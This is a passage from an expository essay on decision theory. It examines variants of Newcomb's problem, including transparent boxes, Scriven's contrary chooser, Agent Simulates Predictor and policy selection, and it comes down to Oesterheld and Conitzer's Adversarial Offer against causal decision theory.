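One reader compared these results to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent list of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could generate leaves some true sentence unprovable. Adding that sentence as an axiom produces a list with its own unprovable sentence, much as XDT+ has its own version of Skalse's problem. The same reader doubted that anyone could define fairness to exclude all such cases, because nobody has a general definition of a Gödel sentence. A theory might avoid this by never finishing its calculation in the problem built against it, but then it gives no advice.

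A problem is fair if any two agents that perform the same act get the same outcome. For every deterministic decision theory that can be expressed in provability logic, the logic of what formal systems can prove about provability, there is a fair problem in which the theory's followers get the second-best outcome and a simple rival's followers get the best. However, for every provably fair problem, some version of UDT gets the best outcome if it is given the right true axioms about what each act leads to. The first result implies that no single version can do this for all fair problems.

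Randomising solves part of this problem. Suppose a Predictor simulates XDT and penalises any participant that makes the same choice. If XDT chooses evenly at random, using random numbers that the Predictor cannot foresee, every participant is equally likely to be penalised. This doesn't work in Skalse's problem, where the contents depend on what XDT permits. It also fails if the Predictor runs both XDT and the participant many times and penalises a participant whose frequencies are too similar. Copies of the participant could then coordinate using a secret random password, but only against a much weaker Predictor that can't read it.

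If no theory is best in every fair problem, it matters more which problems agents are likely to meet. drnickbone raises this as the last of six questions, and one reader thought it mattered more than finding a better definition of fairness. Another reader gave the example of an off-the-shelf stock-trading program. Thousands of nearly identical copies may be running at once, and a copy that fails to predict the others from its own decisions will do worse than it could.

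In such a market, a program of a different design could profit by working out what the common one will do, much as a CDT agent does when it takes box 1. *Sneaky strategies for TDT* ends with a similar ten-box problem. The Predictor simulates agents drawn from its best projections of the future and puts the money in the box they are least likely to take. If nearly all of these agents follow TDT, the few CDT agents win and the TDT agents mostly lose. The problem doesn't mention TDT, and agents following any other theory would be at the same disadvantage if nearly everyone followed it.

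## An agent that knows or can work out the prediction

When a Predictor simulates a TDT agent, a CDT agent can work out what is in the boxes and profit from it, because the forecast is about another agent. An agent may also learn the forecast of its own choice, most easily by looking into the boxes if both are transparent.

Suppose the Predictor keeps its usual rule and puts the $1,000,000 in the box exactly when it predicts one-boxing. The agent sees the contents before it chooses, so it can respond differently to a full box and an empty one. This allows four dispositions.

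| Disposition | On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Forecasts that can come true | Payoff if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | Takes one | Takes one | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-boxes | Takes both | Takes both | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Conforms | Takes one | Takes both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Does the opposite | Takes both | Takes one | Neither | – |

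As MacDermott and colleagues point out, an agent that does the opposite of the displayed forecast makes either forecast false. If the Predictor fills the box, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the Predictor leaves it empty, the agent takes only that box and gets nothing. The Predictor may know exactly what this agent would do in each case and still have no accurate forecast to display. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that nobody can set up the scenario for such an agent unless the Predictor is inaccurate or hides its forecast.

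With a conforming agent, either forecast would come true, so the Predictor decides whether the agent gets $1,000,000 or $1,000. A Predictor that wanted to save money would leave every conformist's box empty. But Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent can choose a better pattern of responses. If it one-boxes whatever it sees, the only accurate forecast is that it will one-box, which pays it $1,000,000. The agent must be willing to leave the $1,000 behind even when it sees that the other box is empty, though an accurate Predictor will never put it in that situation.

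### Forecasting only the response to a full box

Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* avoids the contradiction with a narrower rule. The Predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and puts in the million if it expects one-boxing. This makes an accurate prediction possible for every disposition. An agent that does the opposite of what is predicted would take both boxes if it saw the million, so the Predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent takes only the empty box and gets nothing. Conformists get the million, as agents that always one-box do, and get $1,000 more than those agents on the rare occasions when the Predictor leaves the box empty by mistake.

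A Predictor of this kind is hard to check because its record covers only the boxes it filled. People who see an empty box sometimes protest that they would have left the $1,000 behind if they had seen the million, and nobody can test this. Arbital supposes that everyone who has seen a full box so far has one-boxed, but a Predictor that filled the box only when it was most confident would have the same record, even if it had left the box empty for many people who would have one-boxed.

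Arbital also stipulates that the Predictor can make mistakes, and is right perhaps 99 percent of the time. If it were infallible, an agent looking at the million could infer that it was about to one-box. Two-boxing would then have probability zero, and EDT could not calculate its expected payoff without dividing zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a little uncertainty makes the calculation possible but does not make it sensible. In their example, an agent always takes the left path because it believes that only a cosmic ray damaging its circuits could make it go right, and that such damage would have other bad effects.

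A CDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes. So does an EDT agent, because it already knows that the box is full, and one-boxing would give it no further evidence of the million. When it imagines taking both, it concludes that the Predictor has made a mistake. An EDT agent therefore rarely sees a full box. FDT and UDT agents one-box, because the Predictor puts the million there when it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it. At 99 percent accuracy, an agent that takes one box when it sees the million, and both when it doesn't, expects $990,010. An agent that always takes both expects $11,000.

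Arbital uses this result to argue against the common view that EDT suits people who are impressed by how rich one-boxers are, since EDT agents here end up as poor as CDT agents. Schwarz accepts that nearly all one-boxers leave with $1 million and nearly all two-boxers with $1,000, but he still considers two-boxing rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than one-boxing would. His argument is most vivid when the box is transparent, because the agent can see the money it would decline by one-boxing.

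A causal theorist has less reason to be confident if the Predictor works by simulation. To find out what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the Predictor has to show a simulated copy a full box, so seeing the million is not evidence that the agent is real. A CDT agent that cares about the real participant therefore has the same reason to one-box as when the box is opaque.

A visible forecast can also reveal facts about the rest of the world. Arbital describes a strategy, due to Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota, for an agent that has until the evening to choose. The agent resolves to one-box if and only if the S&P 500 share index rises that day. If it sees a full box in the morning, it buys options that pay off when the index rises. This assumes that the Predictor can forecast the stock market as well as it forecasts the agent. If the index rises on half of all days, the agent gets $1,000 instead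 of $1 million on the other half, so the strategy beats always one-boxing only if the information earns more than $499,500 on average.

### Scriven's contrary chooser

The agent that always does the opposite appeared in print before Newcomb's problem did. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to prove that nobody can predict certain choices, however much they know. He calls a person contrapredictive if they care more about proving the forecast wrong than about any difference between the options. In symbols, the condition is

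u > max ūᵢ − min ūᵢ,

where u is the value to the person of picking an option that nobody predicted, and ūᵢ is the value of option i if somebody did predict it.

A Predictor will fail if it announces its forecast to a person like this. The usual remedy is to keep the forecast secret, but Scriven argues that secrecy may not help. Suppose the chooser has all the Predictor's data and can calculate whatever follows from them before the deadline. If the data imply that the chooser will take option A, the chooser can work this out and will take something else. So the data imply either a false forecast or none at all.

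A contrapredictive person, who wants to prove the Predictor wrong, does better by copying the Predictor's calculation than by choosing at random. If they choose at random among n equally likely options, the Predictor will still be right one time in n. If they know the prediction, they can always defeat it, which raises their expected utility by u/n, where u is the utility of defeating the prediction.

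The obvious objection is that a truly predictable person would be unable to do the opposite of what was predicted. Scriven answers with an experiment in which somebody announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing Predictor would have said, so the chance that none of ten guesses matches is 1 in 1,024. Scriven defied every guess, so he could almost certainly have defied the all-knowing forecast at least once.

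A bystander could seemingly predict that the chooser will do the opposite of whatever the Predictor forecasts. Scriven replies that the chooser may want to prove the bystander wrong too. But a chooser with n options can prove at most n − 1 different forecasts wrong at once, so someone choosing between one box and two can prove either the Predictor or the bystander wrong, but not both if their forecasts differ.

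Scriven also claims that the chooser can falsify a forecast of how often it will take an option. If the Predictor expects the chooser to take it r percent of the time, the chooser takes it (100 − r) percent of the time. This fails when r is 50, because the forecast then comes true. To falsify every forecast, the chooser's frequency has to jump abruptly at some value of r. Scriven recognises the importance of such jumps elsewhere in the same paper, when he discusses the economist Herbert Simon's proof that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact election forecast that comes true even though it changes people's votes. Scriven objects that this can fail if a candidate loses a block of supporters the moment the poll shows them winning.

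If a Predictor announced a probability of one-boxing, and the agent's actual probability varied smoothly with the announcement, at least one announcement would be accurate. A Predictor that can show only a full box or an empty one cannot announce a probability in between, so it may have no accurate prediction available.

### How much calculation each side needs

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) found a hidden premise in Scriven's proof. The Predictor's failure is interesting only if the Predictor has enough computing power to finish its forecast, and the failure happens only if the chooser also has enough to finish copying that forecast. Scriven assumes that both can have enough at once, an assumption Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

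They see no reason to accept it. The Predictor and the chooser each have to follow the other's calculation, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose, to take the simplest case, that each can finish only if it can do at least one step more than the other. Then they can't both finish. If the Predictor can do more steps, it finishes its forecast and the chooser never discovers it, so the forecast is right. If the chooser can do more, the Predictor runs out of steps and has to guess.

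Any given chooser can therefore be predicted by some sufficiently powerful Predictor, though no Predictor can predict every chooser. But Scriven wanted a chooser that no possible Predictor could predict. He might try to get one by letting the chooser calculate for as long as it needs. Lewis and Richardson answer that the Predictor could then do the same. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, both would calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson don't accept as possible even in principle.

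Their reply is convincing when the forecast is secret, but it doesn't help a Predictor with transparent boxes. An agent that can see the forecast doesn't need to calculate it, so a program of a few lines can do the opposite of what was forecast.

Philosophers still disagree about what to conclude from such an agent. Ismael (2016) uses Scriven's argument in *The Paradox of Predictability* to defend a kind of freedom, the ability to act against any forecast one hears. Takács uses the paradox in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* to argue against scientific determinism. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst asks what would happen if a being that knew all the laws and initial conditions met a device that falsifies every forecast it is shown, and finds the existing answers inadequate.

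The contrary agent facing the boxes does not seem to threaten determinism. Its behaviour follows from its program and what it sees, and anyone can predict it correctly if they don't tell the agent the prediction. The predictor just cannot show the agent a prediction that will turn out to be accurate.

### A stronger agent and a weaker Predictor

In Lewis and Richardson's contest, more computing power is always an advantage. In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, which Vladimir Slepnev posted on LessWrong in 2011 and credited to the philosopher Gary Drescher, it costs the agent nearly a million dollars. The boxes are the usual ones, with the large prize hidden. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the Predictor completely. The Predictor can't simulate the agent, but it knows which decision theory the agent follows and how powerful it is. *Agents that can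 predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes Drescher's account of what happens next, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent simulates the Predictor and learns what it forecast.
2. The forecast is now a known fact, and no option the agent considers would alter it. Taking both boxes therefore pays $1,000 more, so the agent will take both whatever the forecast was.
3. The Predictor knows that the agent will run the simulation and reason like this, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
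4. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A weaker agent with the same theory could not run the simulation, so it would still treat the forecast as depending on its choice. It would take one box and get $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than the stronger agent gets.

The weaker side can finish its forecast here, though Lewis and Richardson's analysis might suggest it never could, because the agent wants money and has no interest in surprising anyone. The agent takes both boxes whatever the simulation shows, so the Predictor can correctly forecast its choice without following the simulation, and both sides finish.

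*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar difficulty in bargaining. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. A human player who knows little about UDT, except that it predicts people very well, writes 9. The UDT agent foresees this and writes 1, because any larger number would get it nothing. The better predictor gets $1 and the human gets $9, because a player who can't foresee the opponent's move can, in effect, move first.

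### Why knowing the forecast is different from trusting it

Slepnev also found a formal model of the problem, and *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents it alongside a second model in which the agent does well. Both models use two standard systems of axioms: Peano arithmetic (PA), which deals with whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual foundation of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that everything PA proves is true. One side has more computing power and searches for proofs in PA, while the other has better axioms and searches for proofs in ZFC up to a certain length.

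In both models, the agent looks for a proof that some option leads to $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first option for which it finds such a proof. The Predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the box if it proves that the agent one-boxes.

| | Agent's axioms | Predictor's axioms | What the agent can prove | Result |
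|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts the Predictor | ZFC | PA | The forecast will match its choice | One-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates the Predictor | PA | ZFC | What the forecast is | Two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

In the successful case, ZFC quickly proves that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does, and so if and only if the Predictor fills the box. If ZFC is consistent, the agent can't prove that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. It can prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, so it one-boxes. Because the agent's calculation is finite, PA can also prove that the agent one-boxes, so the Predictor fills the box.

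In the other case, the agent is powerful enough to trace everything the Predictor does. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000, which is the first outcome the agent looks for. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both leads to $1,000, and the agent finds nothing better. ZFC has a short proof that the agent will take both either way, so the Predictor leaves the box empty.

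The successful agent knows that the forecast will be right without knowing what it is, whereas the unsuccessful one knows the forecast but can't prove that it will be right, because PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent. A reader of the post suggests that two-boxing may be the correct choice for the unsuccessful agent, given what it can prove. That is a fair defence, but the agent still ends up with less money. The example also shows how much FDT and UDT leave to whoever writes the program. The Predictor's forecast depends on the agent's procedure in both models, but only one of the two programs takes this into account in its reasoning.

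### How much more the Predictor has to know

The link between an agent's choice and the forecast can also weaken gradually, as the agent learns more of what the Predictor knows. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, describes a Predictor that has all the agent's data and some more. It uses them to calculate a probability ω that the agent will one-box, then fills the box with probability ω. The agent evaluates its options as EDT does and isn't certain what it will choose.

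Hoang proves that the agent prefers two boxes if the Predictor's additional data tell it little about the choice, and one box if they make it almost omniscient. The set-up also yields a simple formula for the boundary. Let p be the agent's own probability that it will one-box. One-boxing then raises the probability of finding the million, compared with two-boxing, by

Var(ω) / p(1 − p),

where Var(ω) is the variance of the Predictor's probability as the agent sees it, a measure of how far the extra data might move the Predictor away from p. The agent should one-box if this is above the usual threshold of 0.001.

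Suppose p is one half. If the extra data would move the Predictor to 0.51 or 0.49, the formula gives 0.0004. One-boxing then gains $400 in expected prize money but costs $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes. If the data would move the Predictor to 0.55 or 0.45, the gain is $10,000 and the agent takes one box. EDT can therefore recommend one-boxing even when the Predictor knows only slightly more about the agent than the agent does. An agent that can simulate the Predictor knows ω exactly, so the Predictor no longer has even that advantage.

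### Whether the problem is coherent and fair

One reader objected that Slepnev's problem assumes a Predictor that both does and does not predict correctly. We assume that the Predictor foresees the agent's choice when we work out what the Predictor does, but when we work out what the agent does, we assume that the simulated Predictor would do the same thing whatever the agent chose. The reader thought that a reliable forecast should change with the choice.

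The formal model shows that the problem is consistent, since the forecast is two-boxing and the agent two-boxes. The agent assumes only that the forecast would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently, as CDT does in the ordinary problem, and not that the forecast is wrong. The objection is better taken as a criticism of the agent than of the problem, since the agent was built to treat forecasts of its procedure as depending on that procedure but stopped doing so merely because it calculated one.

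In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?*, readers debate another complaint, that the payoff depends on more than the agent's choice. The Predictor can foresee only certain kinds of reasoning, so an agent might reach the right decision through reasoning too complicated for the Predictor to follow, and find the box empty. This makes the problem unfair by Yudkowsky's standard. A defender answers by imagining a long series of such problems, in which the Predictor learns from all the earlier ones. It would eventually predict any agent that sticks to a regular policy, whatever the agent's code, so the payoff would depend only on the policy.

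Vanessa Kosoy, who develops theories of learning agents, raised a sharper doubt when she joked about a "predictor" consisting of a single instruction to defect, with a comment in the code claiming that it defects only because it knows the other player will. The equivalent in Newcomb's Problem would be a program that always leaves the large box empty and is labeled a predictor. Obviously nobody should one-box when facing it. If the Predictor is allowed to be much weaker than the agent, the problem needs a way to distinguish real forecasting from this kind of program. Demski agrees that an agent has no reason to cooperate with a sufficiently weak Predictor, but thinks it does have reason to cooperate with stronger ones.

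### Choosing a policy before doing the calculation

The agent in Slepnev's problem would do better if it decided how to act before learning the forecast. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) turns this idea into a procedure. The procedure uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses its rough probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines what the agent does with the results.

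Suppose the agent can run its inductor for n steps, the Predictor can run one for fewer steps, and the agent chooses its policy after fewer still. When it chooses, the agent can't yet tell what the forecast will be, but it knows the forecast will depend on its policy. The Predictor can repeat the agent's early calculation and find out which policy it chose. The agent therefore chooses to one-box, the Predictor fills the box, and the agent keeps to its policy whatever it calculates later.

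The best policy depends on how the Predictor uses its estimate of the probability that the agent will one-box. If it fills the box whenever that probability is at least 95 percent, the agent can take both boxes almost one time in twenty and gain nearly $50 on average. If the amount in the box is proportional to the probability, the agent should always one-box.

The procedure also handles a case that resembles Newcomb's problem with a transparent box. A designer creates an agent to plant flowers but doesn't give it any particular desire to plant them. The designer reads the agent's code and runs it only if it would predictably plant the flowers. The agent finds planting a nuisance but would rather do it than never have existed. If it reasons from the fact that it is already running, it has no reason to plant, just as a CDT agent that sees the million has no reason to leave the $1,000. Demski's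 agent plants the flowers if it chooses its policy before it can tell that it exists. This condition is easy to write into an equation but hard to arrange if the agent starts with information about itself.

Demski calls the method "a dirty trick", mainly because someone has to choose the length of the early stage. If it is too short, the agent's beliefs are still chaotic and it may commit itself to something foolish. If it is too long, the agent already knows the forecast and takes both boxes. The correct length depends on the Predictor, and Demski offers no principle for finding it. Policy-CDT has the same problem with its starting date, except that here the agent has to pick a number of steps in a calculation. In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo suggests using a still shorter run to decide how to use the early one, but someone would still have to choose the length of that first run.

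No choice of length solves Troll Bridge, a problem in which a troll blows up a bridge if and only if the agent crosses it as an experiment. Demski's agent has to try out policies occasionally to learn what they lead to. According to Demski's sketch of a proof, the agent will eventually convince itself that crossing is dangerous and cross only in experiments, even if it takes longer to find the argument.

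### Learning to leave the simulation alone

Kosoy considers an agent that faces the problem repeatedly and learns from experience. If the Predictor bases its forecasts on the agent's past choices, the agent learns that one-boxing for long enough leads to full boxes, and it settles on one-boxing. If the Predictor analyses the agent's code and ignores what the agent does, the agent settles on two-boxing.

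Demski objected that an agent may care too little about later rounds. Suppose the Predictor always expects the agent to repeat its last choice. One-boxing then costs $1,000 now and puts $1,000,000 in the box next round, which is worth it unless the agent values a dollar in the next round at less than a tenth of a cent today. Kosoy answers that an agent this impatient should take both boxes, since it prefers the immediate $1,000 to everything that follows. That seems correct for a Predictor that learns only from past choices.

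Impatience is a less convincing excuse for predictably two-boxing if the Predictor can also reason about the agent before the first round, because even an impatient agent would then find the box full in that round if it was going to one-box. If the last round is known, the agent has no future reason to one-box in it, and a Predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty regardless of what happened before. One-boxing in the previous round then gains nothing either, and the same argument can apply to many earlier rounds.

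Kosoy's fuller proposal gives the agent control over its own computing. At the start of each round, the Predictor sees the agent's current state and tries to simulate what the agent will do. It succeeds unless the agent runs programs that require too much computation for the Predictor to simulate, in which case the Predictor may forecast two-boxing. The agent can learn that the box will be full if it avoids such programs and takes one box. It can also learn exactly how the Predictor calculates its forecasts, but this knowledge guarantees it only $1,000. The agent therefore avoids the computationally demanding simulation and takes one box.

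On this account, extra computing power does not harm an agent that can visibly decline to use it. The agent could use the power to do the opposite of every forecast, as Scriven's chooser would. But it gains nothing by being unpredictable, so the Predictor has no reason to expect it to do so.

The proposal requires the Predictor to see enough of the agent's state and the agent to have learned from similar cases. For an agent that meets the problem only once, Demski suggests practising on smaller versions during the time it has to think. The agent might notice that in some of them it does better by deciding early, while the Predictor can still follow its reasoning. If it notices this only after working out the prediction, Demski grants that its best option is probably to take both boxes.

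## A seller who profits by predicting the buyer

A CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect Predictor expects about $1,000, so it would not pay more than that to play. It gets less than it might have, but nobody takes its money. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a stronger case against CDT, in which the agent gives money to someone else when it could have walked away. People would then have a reason to put CDT agents in that position. Blackmailers have such a reason too, but they need a threat, while a seller needs only two boxes and some idea of what the buyer will choose.

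### Two boxes at a dollar each

In the Adversarial Offer, the seller is the Predictor. She offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday she predicted his choice and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Only B2 holds money if she expected him to buy B1, and both boxes do if she expected him to buy nothing. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about his average gain, and he has no coin or other source of randomness that she can't foresee.

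Whichever box he buys, the chance that it holds money is 0.25, so his expected gain is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

An EDT buyer does this calculation and keeps his dollar.

A CDT buyer uses the probabilities he had before treating his own choice as evidence. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted B1, B2 or no purchase. B1 holds money unless she predicted B1, so the probability that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For B2 it is p₀ + p₁. These two add up to

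2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1, so one of them must be at least 1/2. CDT therefore values at least one box at 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more above its price, and the buyer buys it.

Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller. He can infer from his purchase what she probably predicted, and he now thinks his box is worth 75 cents. He could have foreseen this change of mind before he paid.

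Oesterheld and Conitzer expect FDT to decline the offer, as EDT does. That is right if the seller's forecast models the buyer's decision procedure. But on MacAskill's reading, FDT treats a forecast based on how similar people have chosen as merely correlated with the buyer's choice. An FDT buyer who doesn't know which box those people prefer then values the boxes as a CDT buyer does, buys one, and loses 25 cents on average. This purchase is harder to defend than two-boxing against a statistical Predictor, because the buyer could have kept his money.

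### Paying to avoid the offer

So far the buyer loses money only on average, and one buyer in four gains $2. A defender of CDT could also object that the dispute with EDT is partly about how to calculate an average gain. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a second decision that produces a Dutch book, a set of deals that an agent accepts one by one even though together they guarantee a loss.

The extra decision has to come before the purchase, because a buyer who could return the box afterward for a small fee might foresee returning it and not buy it. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will make the Adversarial Offer on Tuesday unless he pays her $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether he will pay, and he can't commit on Monday to a choice for Tuesday.

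On Monday, the CDT buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday. He treats that purchase like any other uncertain event, and he knows that boxes bought by people like him are usually empty. He therefore expects to lose $0.25 and pays $0.20 to avoid it. He is certain to be $0.20 poorer, although refusing both offers would have cost him nothing.

CDT's advice on Tuesday causes the trouble. Even a buyer who followed EDT on Monday would pay the fee if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday. The seller would prefer him to refuse the fee, since she makes five cents more on average from selling him a box.

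In a strict Dutch book, the person offering the deals should know no more than the victim. A seller who predicts the buyer and fills the boxes herself knows more. But if an independent Predictor filled the boxes and gave them to her closed, she would know no more about their contents than the buyer, and the arithmetic would be the same.

CDT also changes its advice in Newcomb's problem, but there the change comes when the predictor examines the agent, who can no longer influence the box afterward. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer's view differs on the two days only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one. Policy-CDT would refuse to pay on Monday, since buying nothing is a better policy than paying the fee, but it would still buy a box if the seller made only the Tuesday offer.

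### How little the seller has to know

The seller can profit with far less skill than an accuracy of 0.75. Suppose the buyer is sure to buy one of the boxes. By filling one at random, she would already be right half the time. Let her accuracy be one half plus e, and let X be the prize. CDT values at least one box at X/2 − $1 or more above its price, which is positive if X is above $2. The seller's expected profit on each sale is

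$1 − (1/2 − e) × X,

which is positive if X is below $2 / (1 − 2e). Any prize between these limits attracts the buyer and makes money for the seller. At e = 0.05, the limits are $2 and about $2.22. With a prize of $2.10, the buyer thinks that one of the boxes is worth at least five cents more than it costs, and the seller makes an average of 5.5 cents.

Most people are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in people's moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost, or about 62 percent of the rounds that weren't draws, even though its opponents were trying to be unpredictable. A deterministic program whose source code the seller has read is even easier to predict, because she can run it and see which box it buys.

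### Choices that undermine themselves

The Adversarial Offer descends from Death in Damascus, a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. A man can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death has predicted where he will be and is waiting there. If the man decides to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death is there and that he would be safer in Damascus. If he then decides to stay, he has the same kind of reason to leave.

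Neither city is ratifiable, since each stops looking best once the man is sure he will choose it. In the standard Newcomb problem, two-boxing is ratifiable, because it pays $1,000 more whatever the agent believes about the opaque box.

None of the three options in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. Suppose the buyer is sure that he will buy B1. He then thinks that B1 is worth 75 cents on average and that B2 holds $3 with a probability of at least 0.75, so he expects to do at least $1.50 better by buying B2 instead. Likewise, if he is sure that he will buy B2, he expects to do better by buying B1. If he is sure that he will buy nothing, he thinks that each box holds $3 with a probability of at least 0.75, so he expects to gain at least $1.25 by buying one. A rule that permits only ratifiable options therefore rules out all three.

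A rule like this can also permit only an option that looks terrible. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz adds a third city, Homs, to a milder version of the story. A god who has predicted the traveller's destination will spoil his stay in Aleppo or Damascus, a loss of 1 unit. In Homs he faces torture, a loss of 10. But if the god predicted Homs, disasters elsewhere raise the loss to 20 in Homs and 25 in the other two cities. Homs is the only ratifiable choice, since a traveller who is sure he will go there believes that the other cities are even worse. Most people would rather put up with the spoiled stay. Schwarz is unsure what to say, but notes that a traveller could defend Homs much as two-boxers defend taking both boxes, by saying that the god had already arranged the disasters.

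### Buyers who toss coins

A buyer can choose between the boxes by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. The box he buys is then full half the time, so on average he gains $0.50 and the seller loses $0.50. This mixed choice is ratifiable, because a buyer who is sure he will toss the coin thinks the two boxes are equally good and both better than buying nothing.

EDT recommends the coin because buyers who toss it do better than buyers who don't. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about Death in Damascus. Under the usual form of CDT, the buyer never strictly prefers the coin. If he thinks B1 is more likely to be full, he would rather buy B1 than toss the coin. If he thinks the boxes are equally good, he may toss the coin, but he may also choose by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, which the seller can learn. She can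 also break the tie herself by putting an extra cent in B1.

Arif Ahmed turned this indifference into an objection to CDT by charging for the coin. According to a discussion also titled *Dicing with death*, the traveller in Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* can pay a small fee to let an unpredictable coin choose the city. The coin cuts his risk of death from nearly certain to one half. But if he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, he believes he already has an even chance wherever he goes, so he sees no reason to pay. If he thinks one city is safer, the coin looks even worse. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends CDT by questioning both Death's extraordinary powers and the costly coin's role in the story.

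Unpredictability is worth designing into an agent, but only if the seller can't work out what the agent will choose. Neal describes a way to randomise without a coin, by choosing according to whether the digits of one's phone number add up to an even number. People don't know the answer until they work it out, so it feels random to them, but a seller who has the phone number can work it out too. Similarly, a program that gets its random numbers from a formula in its own code is unpredictable only to those who haven't read the code.

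Cooper and colleagues show how this difference affects the best policy when the seller predicts by simulating the buyer. If the simulation takes no box, she chooses at random which box gets the $3. If the buyer and his copy can randomise independently, the best policy is to pick each box half the time. If they cannot, the real buyer always picks the box that his copy picked, which is empty, so the best policy is to buy nothing. But a CDT buyer can't settle on that policy, even if he allows that he might be the copy. If he is the copy, his choice makes no difference as long as the real buyer declines. If he is real, each box has an even chance of holding $3, so he expects to gain 50 cents by buying.

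### The seller's answer to the coin

The seller may not know how a coin will land, but may be able to predict that the buyer will toss it. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let her leave both boxes empty for any buyer she expects to randomise. The mixed choice is no longer ratifiable, because a buyer who is sure he will toss the coin believes both boxes are empty and would rather keep his dollar. Declining isn't ratifiable either, because he would then expect both boxes to be full and would rather buy one.

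This rule removes the coin's advantage, but it may also lose the seller the sale, because a CDT buyer who thinks she expects him to randomise will buy nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest two remedies. In the simpler one, she watches the buyer while he chooses and removes the money if she sees him toss a coin or count out a rhyme. Randomising now causes the boxes to be empty, so a CDT buyer avoids it, and the original argument applies to him again.

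The other remedy is to raise the prize as the buyer becomes more suspicious. Let z be the probability he assigns to both boxes being empty. He must think at least one box has a probability of (1 − z)/2 or more of being full, so a prize above $2 / (1 − z) will tempt him. If z is 0.9, the prize has to exceed $20. The seller must then be very good at predicting, because she loses money if more than one in twenty of the boxes she sells is full.

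The seller's rule resembles Nozick's, under which the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomise. Neal finds Nozick's rule unmotivated and compares it to punishing agents who use logarithms when deliberating. But he also shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose half of all participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The Predictor can tell the two groups apart but can't predict how any individual's randomising will turn out. It predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and it is right about 80 percent of one-boxers and 80 percent of two-boxers.

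An agent that has settled on a 0.8 probability of one-boxing can work out that the Predictor forecast one-boxing and that the million is there. Its decision to randomise screens off its choice from the prediction, so the choice tells it nothing more about the contents. The forecast will certainly be right if the agent takes one box and certainly wrong if it takes two. This violates Neal's condition (k), which requires the forecast to be correct with probability R whichever option the agent takes, even though the Predictor's record is as accurate as advertised.

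Such an agent collects $1,000,200 on average, $200 more than an agent that always one-boxes. If the Predictor fills the box for anybody more likely than not to one-box, an agent could collect almost $1,000,500 on average by one-boxing only slightly more than half the time. Nozick's rule prevents this. Scott Aaronson offers another solution, in which the Predictor fills the box with the same probability that the agent gives to one-boxing. EDT then still recommends always taking one box and CDT always taking two, although the Predictor is right only half the time about an agent that chooses with a fair coin.

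Neal's complaint is fair for Newcomb's problem, where the Predictor gains nothing by punishing players who toss coins. It has less force against the seller, who loses 50 cents on each buyer who tosses a coin and would be foolish to make those buyers the same offer as everyone else.

### Whether such a seller is possible or relevant

A defender of CDT could say that nobody can predict a CDT agent well enough to exploit it. Since any accuracy above one half is enough, the defender would have to claim that such agents are completely unpredictable. People are plainly somewhat predictable, so the defender would also have to say that a predictable person isn't really following CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unsatisfactory because it implies that no deterministic program with known source code could follow CDT.

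Another defence of CDT is that it wasn't designed for such cases, so testing it on them is unfair. This defence is hard to accept from people who cite Newcomb's problem in CDT's favour, because the Adversarial Offer closely resembles that problem. Anyone who wants a theory for predictable agents would still need a different one.

### Staying undecided

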